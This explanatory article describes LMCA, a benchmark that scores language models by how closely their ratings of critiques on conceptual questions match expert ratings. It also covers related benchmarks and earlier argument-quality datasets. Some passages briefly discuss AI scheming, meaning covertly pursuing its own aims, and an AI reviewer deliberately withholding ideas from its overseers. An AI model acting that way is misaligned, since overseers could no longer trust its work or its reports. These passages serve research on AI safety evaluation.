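# Benchmarking language models on conceptual questions by rating individual arguments

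## Questions without an agreed answer, and a benchmark for them

Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) is a benchmark that tests how well language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) judge arguments on questions with no agreed answer. It consists of texts that defend a view, objections to those texts, and human experts' ratings of the objections. The model being tested rates the same objections, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. Topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

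A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare different models on the same tasks. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, benchmark results drive every training decision the course covers, from the mix of data to the choice of which version to release.

Most benchmarks depend on ground truth, meaning a correct answer to each task that the test's makers know independently of the model. Graders compare the model's answers with this answer key. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, works this way. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that benchmark tasks usually have three features: they fit entirely in text, their outputs are easy to grade,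 and they would take a human expert hours rather than weeks. Models now do so well on tests of this kind, including GPQA, that the scores hardly separate one strong model from another. The newsletter recommends giving up one of the three features, and easy grading is one option.

Some questions have no agreed answer to grade a model against. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is the correct moral theory. So nobody can write an answer key that marks a model's "yes" or "no" as right or wrong.

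### What makes a question conceptual

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes LMCA, calls such questions conceptual. Roughly, these are questions for which we have no realistic access to a true answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which we can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

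Whether humans have free will is a clear example. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and there is no experiment or proof that both sides agree would settle it. Yet they have made progress by drawing distinctions and by finding and dropping bad arguments. The definition allows that there may be a fact of the matter about free will, but we can't look it up. The second property excludes pure matters of taste. Two people who disagree about whether coriander is pleasant also have no answer key, but they can't make progress by arguing.

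A question can be hard to answer without being conceptual. One example is whether some algorithm can split any whole number into its prime factors in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Mathematicians agree on what an answer would look like, though finding one may be extremely hard. Cooper and colleagues also list the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. Many empirical questions, such as whether a given chemical can cause cancer, aren't conceptual either, because we know what kind of study to run.

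Many real problems combine conceptual questions with questions that a proof can settle. Suppose a committee has to choose a voting rule. A mathematician can prove whether any rule could meet every requirement on a given list. But which requirements a voting rule ought to meet is a conceptual question, so if no rule can meet them all, the proof doesn't settle which ones to give up.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, also has some questions with agreed answers and some without, and the group behind LMCA has built a separate test, DTBench, that covers both kinds. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 on a model's attitudes. One attitude question concerns Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a guaranteed prize. A reliable predictor has put a larger prize in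 the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. There is a correct answer about what a particular theory recommends here, but no agreed answer about whether you should follow that theory.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes nearly the same distinction within research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. He separates work that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research. Comments on the essay at LessWrong, a discussion forum, clarify that research counts as conceptual in his sense when neither the available experiments nor formal methods help much in evaluating it. Ordinary science is also full of conceptual thoughts, such as a researcher's doubt about whether an instrument measures the right thing. If that is right,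 a question would stop being conceptual once people found a test for it that they all accepted.

### Why measure this ability

The main reason is how developers train models. When a program can check the answer, feedback is easy to get and reliable. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made their rapid gains on such tasks, above all in mathematics and coding. Developers can't train models this way to write essays on free will, because no program can mark them.

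We would therefore expect models to do worse on work that nobody can check, and some evidence suggests they do. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites an early 2026 report on AI agents by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, while published anecdotes suggested they were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. This evidence is only suggestive, because an agent's judgement on a long software task isn't quite the same as skill with philosophical arguments.

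Much of the work on AI risk looks like the kind that models would lag on. Cooper and colleagues observe that much of it concerns systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious reference class, and that people may have to get some things right the first time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of its examples is measurement. Researchers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or probes of the model's internal workings. They then have to judge how well the results apply to a system that could do serious harm, and they can't settle that with another experiment.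 If experts err systematically on such tasks, a benchmark built from their ratings will contain the same errors.

Philosophy and long-range forecasting raise the same difficulty. The ground truth for a forecast about the distant future will arrive eventually, but far too late to train or test a model. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Interest in such questions extends beyond philosophers and safety researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, advertised a four-month fellowship, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The fellow's work includes designing tests of how well Claude reasons in the fellow's own field, on questions with "no single checkable answer".

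Cooper and colleagues argue mostly from timing. Once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, they might produce far more of it, alone or with people, than people could unaided. Much would then depend on whether models reach that point before or after they acquire their more dangerous abilities. It would therefore help to improve the useful skills selectively, which requires being able to measure them. A measure is also a step towards a training signal. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026 that fine-tunes a model on the LMCA ratings, treats small amounts of expert data as one of the main tools available where no program can check the answer.

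*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues against improving models' conceptual reasoning, on the grounds that their relative weakness at it is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe. On this view, the models are already somewhat misaligned, and the weaknesses the project is trying to fix are largely what stops that misalignment from turning into scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The essay williawa is answering accepts that more scheming would be a serious harm but predicts a larger benefit to AI safety. Neither side has measured the two effects, and it's hard to see what experiment could compare them in time to be useful. The objection applies more to training for the ability than to measuring it, since anyone who thinks weak conceptual reasoning keeps us safe has good reason to track how weak it is.

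### How LMCA works in outline

In LMCA, a position is the text being criticized, and a critique is a text meant to refute it. A position can be a single line or an essay of many pages.

One position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which each voter may vote for as many candidates as they like. One claimed advantage is that voters can express their preferences honestly without having to vote strategically. A critique gives the example of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would express her views most naturally. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she does better to vote for A alone, so she still has to think strategically. Four people gave this critique overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The objection is sound, but it leaves much of the case for approval voting intact.

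Besides the overall rating, each rater gives six others, which cover such things as how central the attacked claims are to the position and how clear the critique is. To test a model, researchers give it the position, the critique and the rating instructions, and it has to produce a number for each of the same seven ratings. A model in this role is called a judge model.

The design assumes that people who disagree about whether approval voting is a good system can still largely agree about how much a particular critique weakens an argument. If they can, grading is easy because the scorer only has to compare the model's ratings with human ones, although the human ratings are hard to produce. These expert ratings stand in for ground truth, so a high score on LMCA means that a model agrees with a small group of researchers about which arguments are good, and above all with one of them, Emery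 Cooper, who rated nearly every critique.

Another way to test a model without an answer key is to check it against itself. In the same team's ACCoRD benchmark, one copy of a model estimates the probability of some claim A, and another copy estimates the probability that A and B are both true. The second number should never exceed the first. This check requires no expert opinion on A, but a model could pass every such check and still hold absurd views consistently. A further option is to have people read whole pieces of philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, reports on an essay competition that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI. An AI agent calling itself Clips wanted to enter an essay of about 2,300 words. An essay shows whether a model can build a case of its own, which its ratings of other people's objections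 don't show. But someone has to read every new entry, whereas stored expert ratings can be used to score any number of later models without further work from experts.

### History, size and access

The draft paper, dated 19 September 2025, is by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen, Alexander Kastner and Ethan Perez. At that stage LMCA had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings because some critiques had more than one rater.

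In November 2025 the team shared version 0.1 of the dataset, which they called half-baked, with a limited group. By then the dataset had more than 1,000 rated critiques, of which they were willing to share about 500. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in July 2026 with its old date and counts, so its figures describe the dataset as it was in September 2025.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) came out on 12 August 2026. It is a weighted average in which LMCA counts for 60 per cent and ACCoRD and the DTBench capability questions for 20 per cent each. By then Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, while Perez and a new co-author, Joe Benton, were at Anthropic. Cooper and colleagues reported that LMCA had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Since the draft, the number of critiques had grown by just over half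 and the number of positions by about a quarter, which raised the average from 2.2 critiques per position to 2.6. This is an improvement because one way of scoring a model compares critiques of the same position, and 163 of the draft's 442 positions had only one critique.

LMCA is not public, but researchers can request access from Redwood Research through an online form. For the first release, applicants had to read and accept a data-sharing policy, and the team said it would usually consider only people or organisations it already knew or whose work it could assess very easily. The stated purpose was research on AI safety or related topics. Restricting access makes a benchmark's test items less likely to leak into the training data of new models, but it also prevents most outsiders from reading the ratings and deciding whether they agree. The LMCA scores that Epoch AI publishes are not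 an independent test, because Epoch AI takes them from the team's own public leaderboard.

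## The case for rating arguments instead of verdicts

LMCA depends on a few claims about what people can judge. Cooper and colleagues hold that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions, and that this is easier and less subjective than evaluating verdicts, the bottom-line answers to those questions. They think it gets easier still when the rater also sees the claims and theories an argument responds to and the arguments people have already made. Sometimes it's also easier to rate one feature of an argument, such as how central its target is, than to rate the whole argument. They also claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach verdicts.

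They admit that these claims are hard to justify from theory, so they offer observations about philosophy instead. Few of its large debates have ended in agreement, yet people on both sides often accept that a particular argument is important. Textbooks also mostly teach arguments rather than answers.

This is decent evidence that philosophers can agree on which arguments deserve attention, but they may still disagree about how much those arguments weaken a position. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism might put the same objection on a reading list, even if one thinks it barely weakens the theory and the other thinks it nearly refutes it. LMCA requires a numerical rating of how much an argument weakens a position, which is harder to agree on than a reading list.

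### Two objections to utilitarianism

Cooper and colleagues explain their claims with an example. Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory, and Bob considers two possible replies.

Bob could use the trolley problem to attack consequentialism, the claim within utilitarianism that the goodness of an act depends only on its consequences. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. So our moral attitudes seem to depend on more than consequences.

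Alternatively, Bob could argue that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy people. Total well-being is then infinite, and saving a life doesn't increase it, because infinity plus a finite amount is still infinity. So a theory that ranks acts by total well-being can't explain why saving the life is better than doing nothing.

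Neither reply settles whether utilitarianism is true, but we can still say a lot about them. If Alice hasn't mentioned either problem, both replies are sensible. The trolley objection is more central, since utilitarianism requires consequentialism. The infinity objection is easier to make solid, whereas the trolley objection will always rely on intuition. Alice could accept all of this and remain a utilitarian.

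The strength of each objection also depends on what Alice wrote. If she defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant to her position, though its reasoning is as sound as before. The trolley objection is just as strong. If she instead admits that utilitarianism has counterintuitive implications and explains why she accepts them, a minimal version of the trolley objection becomes weak, because it only repeats what she has granted. To strengthen it, Bob would have to answer her explanation. Her admission does not weaken the infinity objection.

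Context makes rating easier partly by narrowing the question. It's easier to judge how much Bob's paragraph weakens Alice's page than how good the trolley objection is in general. But the rating then depends on what Alice wrote. Bob may get a high rating because he has found a deep problem with utilitarianism, or because Alice left out an obvious point that a better defender would have covered. The context also can't include everything relevant, and some of the disagreements among LMCA's raters came from uncertainty about how much background knowledge to assume.

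### When the rater has to judge the verdict anyway

A rater can't assess some critiques without taking a side on the verdict. A position may depend openly on a disputed claim, such as that God exists or that you should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and the critique may simply deny that claim. Cooper and colleagues concede that the rater then has to settle the disputed question to rate the critique's strength and correctness.

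Intuition pumps, which are examples designed to draw out a particular intuition, raise a milder form of the same problem. LMCA's raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced the ratings. The examples a person finds compelling often match the verdict they already accept. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in how people read the texts, though they add that other raters might have produced different results. This caveat is important because raters who shared most of their intuitions would rarely disagree about critiques that use intuition pumps, even if every rating reflected a verdict.

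People may also be better at evaluating bad arguments than good ones. Hoffmann and Catrambone observe that many people think it impossible to give criteria for identifying good arguments. They defend the weaker claim that we can at least identify features of objectively bad ones, and offer eight criteria with instructions for applying them. If only the weaker claim is right, we should expect raters to agree on which critiques are hopeless but have more trouble judging how far a decent critique succeeds.

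Some evidence suggests that a single feature can be easier to judge than the whole. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, includes questions that present an argument and ask what it assumes, or which statement would refute it if true. Cooper and colleagues point out that these questions are essentially about centrality, because the candidate only has to judge how the statement would affect the argument if it were true. The LSAT has an answer key, so its writers evidently think such questions have right answers. But LSAT arguments are short and the answers are all-or-nothing. On LMCA's material, raters often couldn't say whether a critique was central but weak or strong but peripheral, so the scoring uses only the product of the two ratings.

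### From single arguments to a verdict

The claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach verdicts has the weakest support. Cooper and colleagues observe that people typically construct and consider arguments when they want to reach a conclusion in philosophy. This is true, but it doesn't show how often the conclusions they reach this way are correct.

Work on AI debate, an older line of research related to LMCA, rests on the same assumption. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise the better case even on a question they couldn't have answered alone. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by counting how often the judge is right, but they can't do that for free will. Cooper and colleagues say their central aim is to enable AI for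 debate on conceptual issues, and they face some of the same difficulties as the earlier work. One is obfuscated arguments, which are so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw in them. LMCA has a clarity rating partly for this reason.

In *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, the research non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether judgements about parts of an argument reveal anything about the whole. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step, without the review or the other steps. When people judged the main claim without an argument, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judgements of single steps did separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, because people spotted implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

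This is mildly encouraging for LMCA. But the review settles whether a claim about it is true, and one bad step can be enough to make an argument of this kind fail. Disputes about utilitarianism seldom work like that. They involve many objections, each of which may weaken the view somewhat, and a person has to weigh them all.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains why the weighing is hard. Splitting a difficult judgement into parts helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but how far this holds in alignment research is an open question, according to the paper. Someone then has to combine the separate judgements. Suppose ten research papers each give evidence that an AI system isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is false, all ten fail, and a reader who counted them as independent evidence will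 be far too confident. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way of handling this kind of dependence.

A position might face five objections, each of which would remove 30 per cent of a reader's confidence on its own. If the objections are independent, the reader should keep 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, of the original confidence. If all five rest on the same intuition, the reader should keep close to 70 per cent. The five ratings are the same in both cases. Each rating in LMCA concerns a single critique, so LMCA doesn't test whether a model notices the difference. A model could therefore match every expert rating and still be poor at reaching verdicts.

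It could also miss a decisive objection that nobody had written down. In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, one commenter asks how we could know whether an AI reviewer has overlooked something. A person can usually check whether an idea the reviewer suggests belongs, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that, unless the AI is deliberately holding ideas back, this looks much like the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in other fields. He may be right, but rating critiques that other people have supplied doesn't measure whether a model can find the missing ones.

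### Whether anyone can evaluate conceptual work

This approach assumes that experts can evaluate conceptual work reasonably well, which some people doubt. As Carlsmith describes it, people think about a conceptual question, argue, and come to a view, but no later result shows who was right. He considers the human record on such questions "pretty weak" compared with the record in the empirical sciences, because disagreement is so widespread and persistent. Still, he believes that human thinking provides some signal, and that philosophy, ethics and politics have made progress.

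A commenter on the essay is more pessimistic, arguing that people with good judgement often work out what is going on in a science from hints and indirect evidence, and later use stronger evidence to force everyone else to agree. In the commenter's view, philosophers have no such stronger evidence, so bad ideas survive. As a result, it isn't common knowledge who the bad philosophers are, and they can rise through the ranks and hire others like them.

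If this is even partly right, it's a problem for a benchmark built on expert ratings, because nobody has an independent way to identify the experts. High agreement among LMCA's raters wouldn't answer the objection, since people who shared the same bad ideas would also agree. The problem may be worse in ethics than in most subjects. In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith raises the possibility that ethics is especially difficult to evaluate, or that it is specific to humans rather than objectively correct. If it is specific to humans, a rating of a moral argument would partly reflect the rater's own values.

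A partial check might be to have people rate old arguments about questions that evidence has since settled. Carlsmith notes that some once-theoretical claims about deceptive AI have become testable as AI systems have improved. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes testing AI agents in a similar way, on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Even a good result would leave some doubt about questions that never become testable.

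### Three tests that keep an answer key

Researchers, including the LMCA team, have also looked for tasks that are close to conceptual reasoning but have a right answer. Such tasks avoid relying on expert opinion about which arguments are good, but each of the three tests below measures something narrower than conceptual reasoning.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Let A be the claim that there are objective moral truths, and B the claim that utilitarianism is correct. Suppose one copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.3, and another copy gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. A is true whenever "A and B" is true, so A must be at least as probable. We can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about moral truth. Cooper and colleagues used models to generate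 close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all about probabilities or preference orderings. They checked and approved 567 themselves, and only those count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for models whose answers humans can't grade. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, was consistent most of the time but sometimes evaluated equivalent positions very differently. In the cases they show, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 per cent. A weak player can see that the two evaluations can't both be right, but not which one is wrong.

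Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. They asked 15 models for probabilities about share returns and measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of returns, but 0.8167 instead of 0.7833 to the combined range. Anyone who bought bets on the two ranges and sold a bet on the combined range at those prices would profit whatever happened.

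More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so consistency may be a useful sign of good judgement. But Andrews and Sarkar could discover this only because they could compare the forecasts with actual share returns, and no such comparison is possible for moral theories. They also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so a poor ACCoRD score might partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

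DTBench's scored questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives information about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an open box holds $1,000, a closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. It values taking only the closed box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both gains you $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so it recommends taking both. A model that mixes up the two recommendations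 has made a mistake, whichever theory is right.

Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the scored questions, and Emery Cooper checked the answers. Random guessing would score 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 was getting 98 per cent right by August 2026, so the test can hardly separate the strongest models any more. It also doesn't measure how well a model judges which theory to accept. The unscored attitude questions come closer to this. Epoch AI's data include how often a model's answers to them match evidential decision theory, but this describes the model's leaning and doesn't grade it.

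In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) set out to test moral reasoning separately from moral values. They used a language model to extract standard arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts then removed about a third of the arguments after review. The model being tested sees either the premises or the conclusion and has to supply the other. In one argument, the premises are that refusing a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, and that refusing isn't irrational. The conclusion to recover is that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

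The researchers scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a model's statements that match the reference argument with the share of the reference argument that the model found. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Follow-up experiments showed that much of the shortfall came from the format. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply, its score on that task rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A model could also score zero for splitting one reference claim into two correct halves. The grader was a language model that agreed only moderately with a human, and there is no human baseline.

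On questions where models had to supply the conclusion, removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered their scores and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models were reconstructing well-known arguments they had learned in training. The test can therefore show that a model knows how a standard moral argument fits together, but the researchers say it doesn't show that the model can apply a moral theory to a new case. It also can't show whether the model recognises a bad argument, because bad arguments can be reconstructed correctly too.

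## Choosing the positions, the critiques and the raters

To test whether models can recognise bad arguments, researchers need good and bad arguments that aren't easy to tell apart at a glance. For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues took positions from a wide range of sources. The draft of September 2025 gives these counts:

| Source | Positions |
|---|---|
| Books | 168 |
| Magazines, blogs and online forums | 108 |
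| Mainly written by language models | 68 |
| Volunteers' philosophy coursework | 41 |
| Other datasets | 28 |
| Written by hand | 27 |

The figures add up to 440, two fewer than the 442 positions in the dataset. The categories overlap a little, because models helped with some of the coursework and a few of the hand-written positions. Of the positions from other datasets, 24 come from transcripts of competitive debates. The team also made a few items from LSAT questions.

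Nearly two in five positions came from books. Arguments developed for publication usually take some effort to refute, so they make good test material. But a model may have read both the famous arguments and the well-known replies to them in training. It could then recognise a standard objection without working out whether the objection applies to the text it was given. Kierans and colleagues saw signs of such recall in their test of moral arguments. This is less of a problem for LMCA because its ratings are new and not public.

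*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that only a small minority of the items in version 0.1 concerned subjects the team especially cared about, such as AI safety and decision theory, and that the team planned to raise that share over the following months. A score on that version therefore mostly showed how well a model judged arguments about other subjects. To use it as evidence of how well the model judges arguments about AI safety, we would have to assume that the skill carries over.

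### Finding critiques that models misjudge

Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the draft. More are easy to generate, but an expert needs at least several minutes to rate each one, so the team had to choose which were worth rating. Its method resembles active learning, in which researchers ask people to label the examples that existing models are uncertain about.

The team had language models write many critiques, then had some of its best judge models rate them all. It kept critiques on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the best judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. People made the final selection from both groups, looking for diversity, suitability and interest.

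Disagreement between judges is useful because at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose one judge rates a critique 0.9 and another rates it 0.2. Whatever rating the expert gives, the two judges' errors must add up to at least 0.7. If both judges had rated it 0.1, they would probably have been right, and the expert would have spent ten minutes only to confirm their rating.

Looking for disagreement can't uncover a mistake that all the judges make. For example, every judge might give 0.9 to a fluent critique that misses the point. Adding highly rated critiques catches some of these cases. Cooper and colleagues describe no similar step for good critiques that every judge rates low, so LMCA may contain few model-written critiques of that kind.

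Another reason to leave out easy critiques is that, with ratings from 0 to 1, adding many obviously weak ones can make the results less informative, as Cooper and colleagues point out. A model's score then depends partly on whether it gives a hopeless critique 0.02 or 0.08, a difference that doesn't matter, and less on whether it can find the one good critique among them. Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, because adding a question with a correct answer key can't make their results less informative.

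Selecting critiques on which the filtering models disagree biases the benchmark against those models. Suppose judges A, B and C are equally good, and each misjudges 10 critiques out of 100. The team uses A and B as filters, and they never misjudge the same critique. They therefore disagree on 20 critiques, which go into the benchmark. A is wrong on 10 of the 20, and B is wrong on the other 10. If C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, C will be wrong on about 2, so it will look far better than A and B even though all three are equally good.

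The real bias must be much smaller than this, because different models tend to make similar mistakes, people chose the final critiques, and about half the critiques in the dataset weren't written by models. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the selection pressure towards critiques that judges overrate was fairly weak. But Cooper and colleagues don't say which models they used as judges, so readers can't tell which models' scores to adjust. The bias could also exaggerate progress, because a model released after the selection can't have been used as a judge in it.

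Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) had already worried about this kind of selection. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, they considered having people compare whichever pair of arguments a statistical model was least sure about at each step. They decided against it, partly because data collected this way is biased for other uses, and fixed their comparisons in advance instead. Fixing comparisons in advance works when judgements are easy to collect, but for LMCA, a random sample of model-written critiques would have used up much of the experts' time on critiques that any decent judge would reject.

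### Too few positions with good and bad critiques

One LMCA position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both premises appear to be purely descriptive, but it follows from them that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

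Two of the critiques open with the same sentence, which grants that the argument is valid but denies that it gets from "is" to "ought". One then wrongly says that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The other critique says that the second premise is the normative one, since it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

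A pair like this is valuable because a judge can't tell the critiques apart by topic, tone or opening and has to follow the reasoning. But relatively few positions in the draft had a good spread of critiques. Only 279 of the 442 positions had two or more critiques, and many had only bad ones.

Scores that compare critiques of the same position need at least two critiques per position, and a position with several bad critiques adds little information. With one good critique and nine bad ones, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the good critique. The other 36 compare two bad critiques, and the difference in their human ratings may be mostly noise. Giving less weight to pairs with similar ratings reduces this problem, but it doesn't add pairs that contrast good critiques with bad ones. The draft's ranking results use 856 pairs from 255 positions, and Cooper and colleagues say that the lack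 of spread makes scores of this type somewhat noisy.

### Clues in authorship and length

Cooper and colleagues report that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a distinct style. They suspect that a model could therefore do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways". For example, a judge that gave 0.8 to any long critique in the team's style and 0.1 to anything that sounded like a chatbot would often rank two critiques correctly without checking the reasoning in either.

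It's hard to say how strong this correlation is. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes one set of test items in which 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. Models wrote 58 of them and people wrote 42. If models wrote about half of all the critiques in that set, as they did in the draft, they were only moderately over-represented among the worst. Cooper and colleagues give no similar count for the best critiques, where the team's own writing may be an easier clue to the rating.

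Models don't necessarily use the clue, and some have the opposite tendency. Before training, the open-weight model in that study rated 29 per cent of the very weak model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10 per cent of the very weak human-written ones. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its ratings. The filtering could also explain some of the gap, since it favoured model-written critiques that judges overrate. We can't separate the two explanations with these figures. A later experiment in the same study rewrote the critiques to test how much a trained judge relied on style.

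The correlation could also affect the human ratings. LMCA's rating procedure hides the source of each critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. A rater who has read hundreds of weak model-written critiques may expect the next one to be weak too, and so interpret it less charitably when it's ambiguous.

Length is a more complicated clue than authorship, because a critic often needs space to explain why a premise fails. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the good critique is much longer than the bad one, and the extra sentences contain the actual reason. *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) reports that two groups of researchers found people's judgements less reliable for longer texts, while another found better judgements for longer arguments.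 In a further study, quality scores peaked at 210 to 270 characters. LMCA shouldn't remove every link between length and quality, but it should include more long critiques that fail and more short ones that succeed.

Leaving out the model-written critiques would weaken the authorship clue. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to check whether training models to be cautious about gambles changed how well they judge arguments, and it describes its copy as 287 positions with 763 human-written critiques. If that is right, a judge couldn't gain anything there by recognising a chatbot's prose. It could still favour the LMCA team's own style, and the set would lack the critiques the team had chosen for being hard.

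### Earlier collections of rated arguments

Researchers had been collecting ratings of arguments for well over a decade before LMCA. Ivanova and colleagues found 32 datasets on argument quality, most of them drawn from essays, debate websites, forums and news articles. Much of the early work scored student essays on one feature at a time, such as organisation or clarity of thesis. Researchers who scored the strength of an essay's argument defined it by how many readers the essay would persuade.

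Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, tried to bring order to the field. Drawing on theories of argument going back to Aristotle, they divided quality into three parts:

- Cogency is logical quality. A cogent argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and give enough reason to accept it.
- Effectiveness is success in persuading an audience. It includes the author's credibility, the emotional appeal and the style.
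- Reasonableness is how much the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the whole audience could accept. It includes how well the argument deals with objections.

One of their examples is the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and executing someone violates that right. The reasoning looks sound and the wording is clear, so the argument does well on cogency if we accept the premise. But a reader who is upset about a particular murder may reject the premise and so not be persuaded.

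Wachsmuth and colleagues defined narrower dimensions within the three parts, for a total of 15 including overall quality. Three experts rated 320 arguments on all of them. According to Ivanova and colleagues, the taxonomy became a standard reference and helped to move the field from single scores towards several scores per argument. LMCA's seven ratings continue this approach but serve a narrower purpose. None of them corresponds to effectiveness, and an appeal to authority earns a critic no credit for strength, even if it would persuade many readers.

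A rater of an LMCA critique only has to decide how much one objection weakens one text. This also avoids a problem with judging whether an argument is reasonable. On a strict view, an argument is good enough only if it answers every possible objection, and there may be infinitely many.

IBM took nearly the opposite approach in work related to Project Debater, its system for debating with people. It collected large numbers of short arguments and asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, whether each one would be useful in a speech. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) introduced about 5,300 such arguments. The researchers expected efficient phrasing to raise the ratings and typos to lower them. That standard makes sense for a speech but has little to do with whether an argument is right.

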